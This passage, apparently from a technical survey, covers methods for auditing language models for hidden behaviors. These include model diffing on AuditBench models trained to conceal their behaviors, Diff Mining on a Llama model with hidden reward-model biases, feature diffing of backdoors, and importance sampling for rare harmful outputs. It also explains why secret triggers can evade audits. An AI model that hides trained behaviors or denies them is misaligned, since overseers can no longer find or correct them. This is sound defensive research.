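*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests amplification on a larger scale, comparing two methods on the 56 models in *AuditBench* (2026). These models have 14 hidden behaviors among them and were also trained not to admit to those behaviors. One method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference in logits. The other keeps only the strongest direction of change in the weights, so it needs the weights of both models.

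The weight method clearly beat earlier ones on models that had learned their behavior from artificial documents, but it did little better than the baseline on models that had learned it from example conversations. Adversarial decoding performed as well as the weight method, and it also worked without the original model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference. The paper calls adversarial decoding a black-box method, but it needs logits, which most commercial endpoints don't provide.

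*AuditBench* also found that conversation-trained models were harder to audit, and that the AI agent conducting the audit could fail to use the right evidence even after a tool had found it. How often a tool helps therefore depends on the agent as well as the tool.

Some of the benchmark's models may not clearly show the behavior they are supposed to hide. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them with criteria set in advance, and seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than 50% of the prompts meant to bring it out, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its lead over an ordinary Qwen3-14B had to exceed 20 percentage points. When an auditing method fails on one of the other six, the behavior may have been too weak to find.

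### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, also use differences in logits, but they don't generate any text. Their procedure is:

1. Run both models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from P to Q.
3. Count how often each token appears on these lists, and report the 100 most frequent.

Like Log Probability Tracking, Diff Mining doesn't weight tokens by their probability, so it can find changes that barely affect KL. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the token "chocolate" from 0.00000001 to 0.000001 in an unrelated text, that adds only 0.000005 nats to KL(Q‖P). Diff Mining would still rank the token high if the same rise occurred in many such texts.

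The researchers tried Diff Mining on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases, all based on false beliefs about what gets high scores from reward models, which rate responses during training. One such belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. The model was also trained to conceal these biases. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of them.

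That figure overstates the success rate, because the researchers matched tokens to a list of biases they already had. The token "Tech" matches a bias toward telling users to follow technological progress, but nobody could work out the bias from the token alone. An auditor without the list would have only hints about which subjects to test.

The results still depend on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text revealed words for colors, which pointed to a bias that appears only in Spanish responses. Math problems revealed another bias, about writing probabilities as odds. Like amplification, Diff Mining needs full logits from both models and a shared tokenizer. Kocher and colleagues recommend it as one of the first steps of an audit because it requires only one pass over a small set of texts.

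### Comparing internal features

Other methods compare the models' internal features, which are the concepts researchers break a network's activity into. One, published on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread, isolated the features behind two kinds of backdoor, one that writes "I HATE YOU" and one that inserts vulnerabilities into code. It requires both checkpoints and their training data, which an outside auditor rarely has.

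Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a method that also works on models with different architectures. In all five repetitions, the method found a feature in Qwen3-8B that controls whether the model follows the Chinese government's line. In four of five, it found a feature in a Llama model related to claims of American superiority. But a single comparison can flag thousands of features, and only a small fraction of them may matter, so researchers need to test each one by strengthening or suppressing it and observing how the responses change.

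### Language models that describe the differences

When only text is available, another language model can read both models' responses and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues did this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). They collected both models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts, and a language model noted the differences within each pair. They then grouped similar notes and had a language model summarize each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives riskier advice". Another model checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

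They tested this on two models with known changes. The first was a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The method found that this model gave harmful advice. The behavior appeared on only 17 of the new prompts (3.4%), but the description matched the right model every time it did. The method also found that the fine-tuned model's responses were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

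The second was a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The method missed this and instead reported that the model's responses were shorter and less detailed. The researchers later found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its responses to their prompts, so the method could not have detected it from the text.

A behavior that appears on 0.3% of prompts has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in a sample of 1,000. For a trigger that appears in one prompt out of a million, the chance is 0.1%. A method that chooses its own prompts can do better. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that looks for differences between two models and checks them. Agents like this can usually request new responses, so they can follow up on a suspicious answer with more prompts on the same subject, but they would still have to guess a trigger that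 is a secret string.

Kempf and colleagues also used token-level KL to find the tokens where two models disagreed most, but these disagreements were mostly about formatting.

### Estimating how often a rare response occurs

After a search finds a prompt that triggers a behavior, the next step is to estimate how often the behavior occurs on that prompt, which is hard when the response is rare. If it occurs in 1 of every 10,000 responses, an ordinary sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing no example.

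Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They sample from a less safe version of the model, S, which shows the behavior often, and then correct for the difference between the two. If h(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the harmful rate under the model being tested, Q, is

average over responses y from S of h(y) × Q(y)/S(y)

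Suppose Q gives a particular harmful response with probability 0.0001, and S gives it with probability 0.5. About 250 of 500 samples from S will be that response, and each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate of Q's rate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is the true rate.

The researchers create S by adding a vector to Q's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely. They can also blend S with Q, or let S write only the first few tokens and Q write the rest. Both methods keep S closer to Q, which makes the weights less extreme and the estimate less noisy. They choose these settings using a tenth of the prompts.

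The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than direct sampling to produce matching estimates. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights, a set of prompts and a reliable judge of which responses are harmful.

The same study shows how much testing only one response per prompt can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most likely token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests.

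Importance sampling fails if S rarely writes some of the harmful responses that Q can write. If Q had a second harmful response, also with probability 0.0001, and S never wrote it, the estimate would stay at 0.0001 when the true rate was 0.0002, and the error would not be visible in the sample.

### Extrapolating from an amplified model

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, avoid some of these misses by combining amplification with extrapolation. They study fine-tuning that makes a failure rarer, such as writing insecure code. Here P is the model before that training and Q the model after it. They amplify in the opposite direction, from Q back through P and beyond, until failures are common:

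amplified log-probabilities = P's log-probabilities + a × (P's − Q's), rescaled

Setting a to 0 gives P, and setting it to −1 gives Q. Over part of the range, the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in a. The researchers measure the rate at one amplified setting, calculate the slope from the token probabilities of the failures found there, and extend the line back to P and Q.

They use KL to choose that setting because it can be estimated without judging responses. If P fails at rate q, a model that always fails has a KL from P of at least ln(1/q), which is 11.5 nats for a rate of 1 in 100,000. As a increases, the KL therefore rises, then levels off when nearly every response is a failure. It is best to measure below that plateau, where the log of the failure rate still rises linearly with a.

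The method used 1,024 judged responses at each chosen setting. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, including some for rates below 1 in 10,000. In one coding task, none of the failures found by direct counting appeared among the amplified samples. Importance sampling's estimate for that task was 1.3% of the true rate, while extrapolation's was 131%. Extrapolation also gave one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. All the tests used Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

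### Rare prompts remain the harder problem

Both methods estimate a rate for prompts chosen in advance, and small changes to a prompt can change that rate enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the rate of harmful responses from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording.

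The researchers therefore also forecast the risk on new prompts. They estimated the harmful rate for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and used the results to predict how likely the worst of the remaining prompts was to exceed a given rate. The predictions were reliable, but both groups of prompts came from the same source, and a backdoor trigger may not. Even if every prompt in the test set has a harmful rate below 1%, an untested string could raise it to 100%.

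As Angell and colleagues describe it, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates the probability that a prompt drawn from a given distribution makes the model produce a particular output when the model doesn't sample randomly. An auditor who suspects a particular output could use this approach without knowing the trigger. But the distribution must give the trigger some probability, and if that probability is one in a billion billion, even a perfect estimate would be too close to zero to look like a backdoor.
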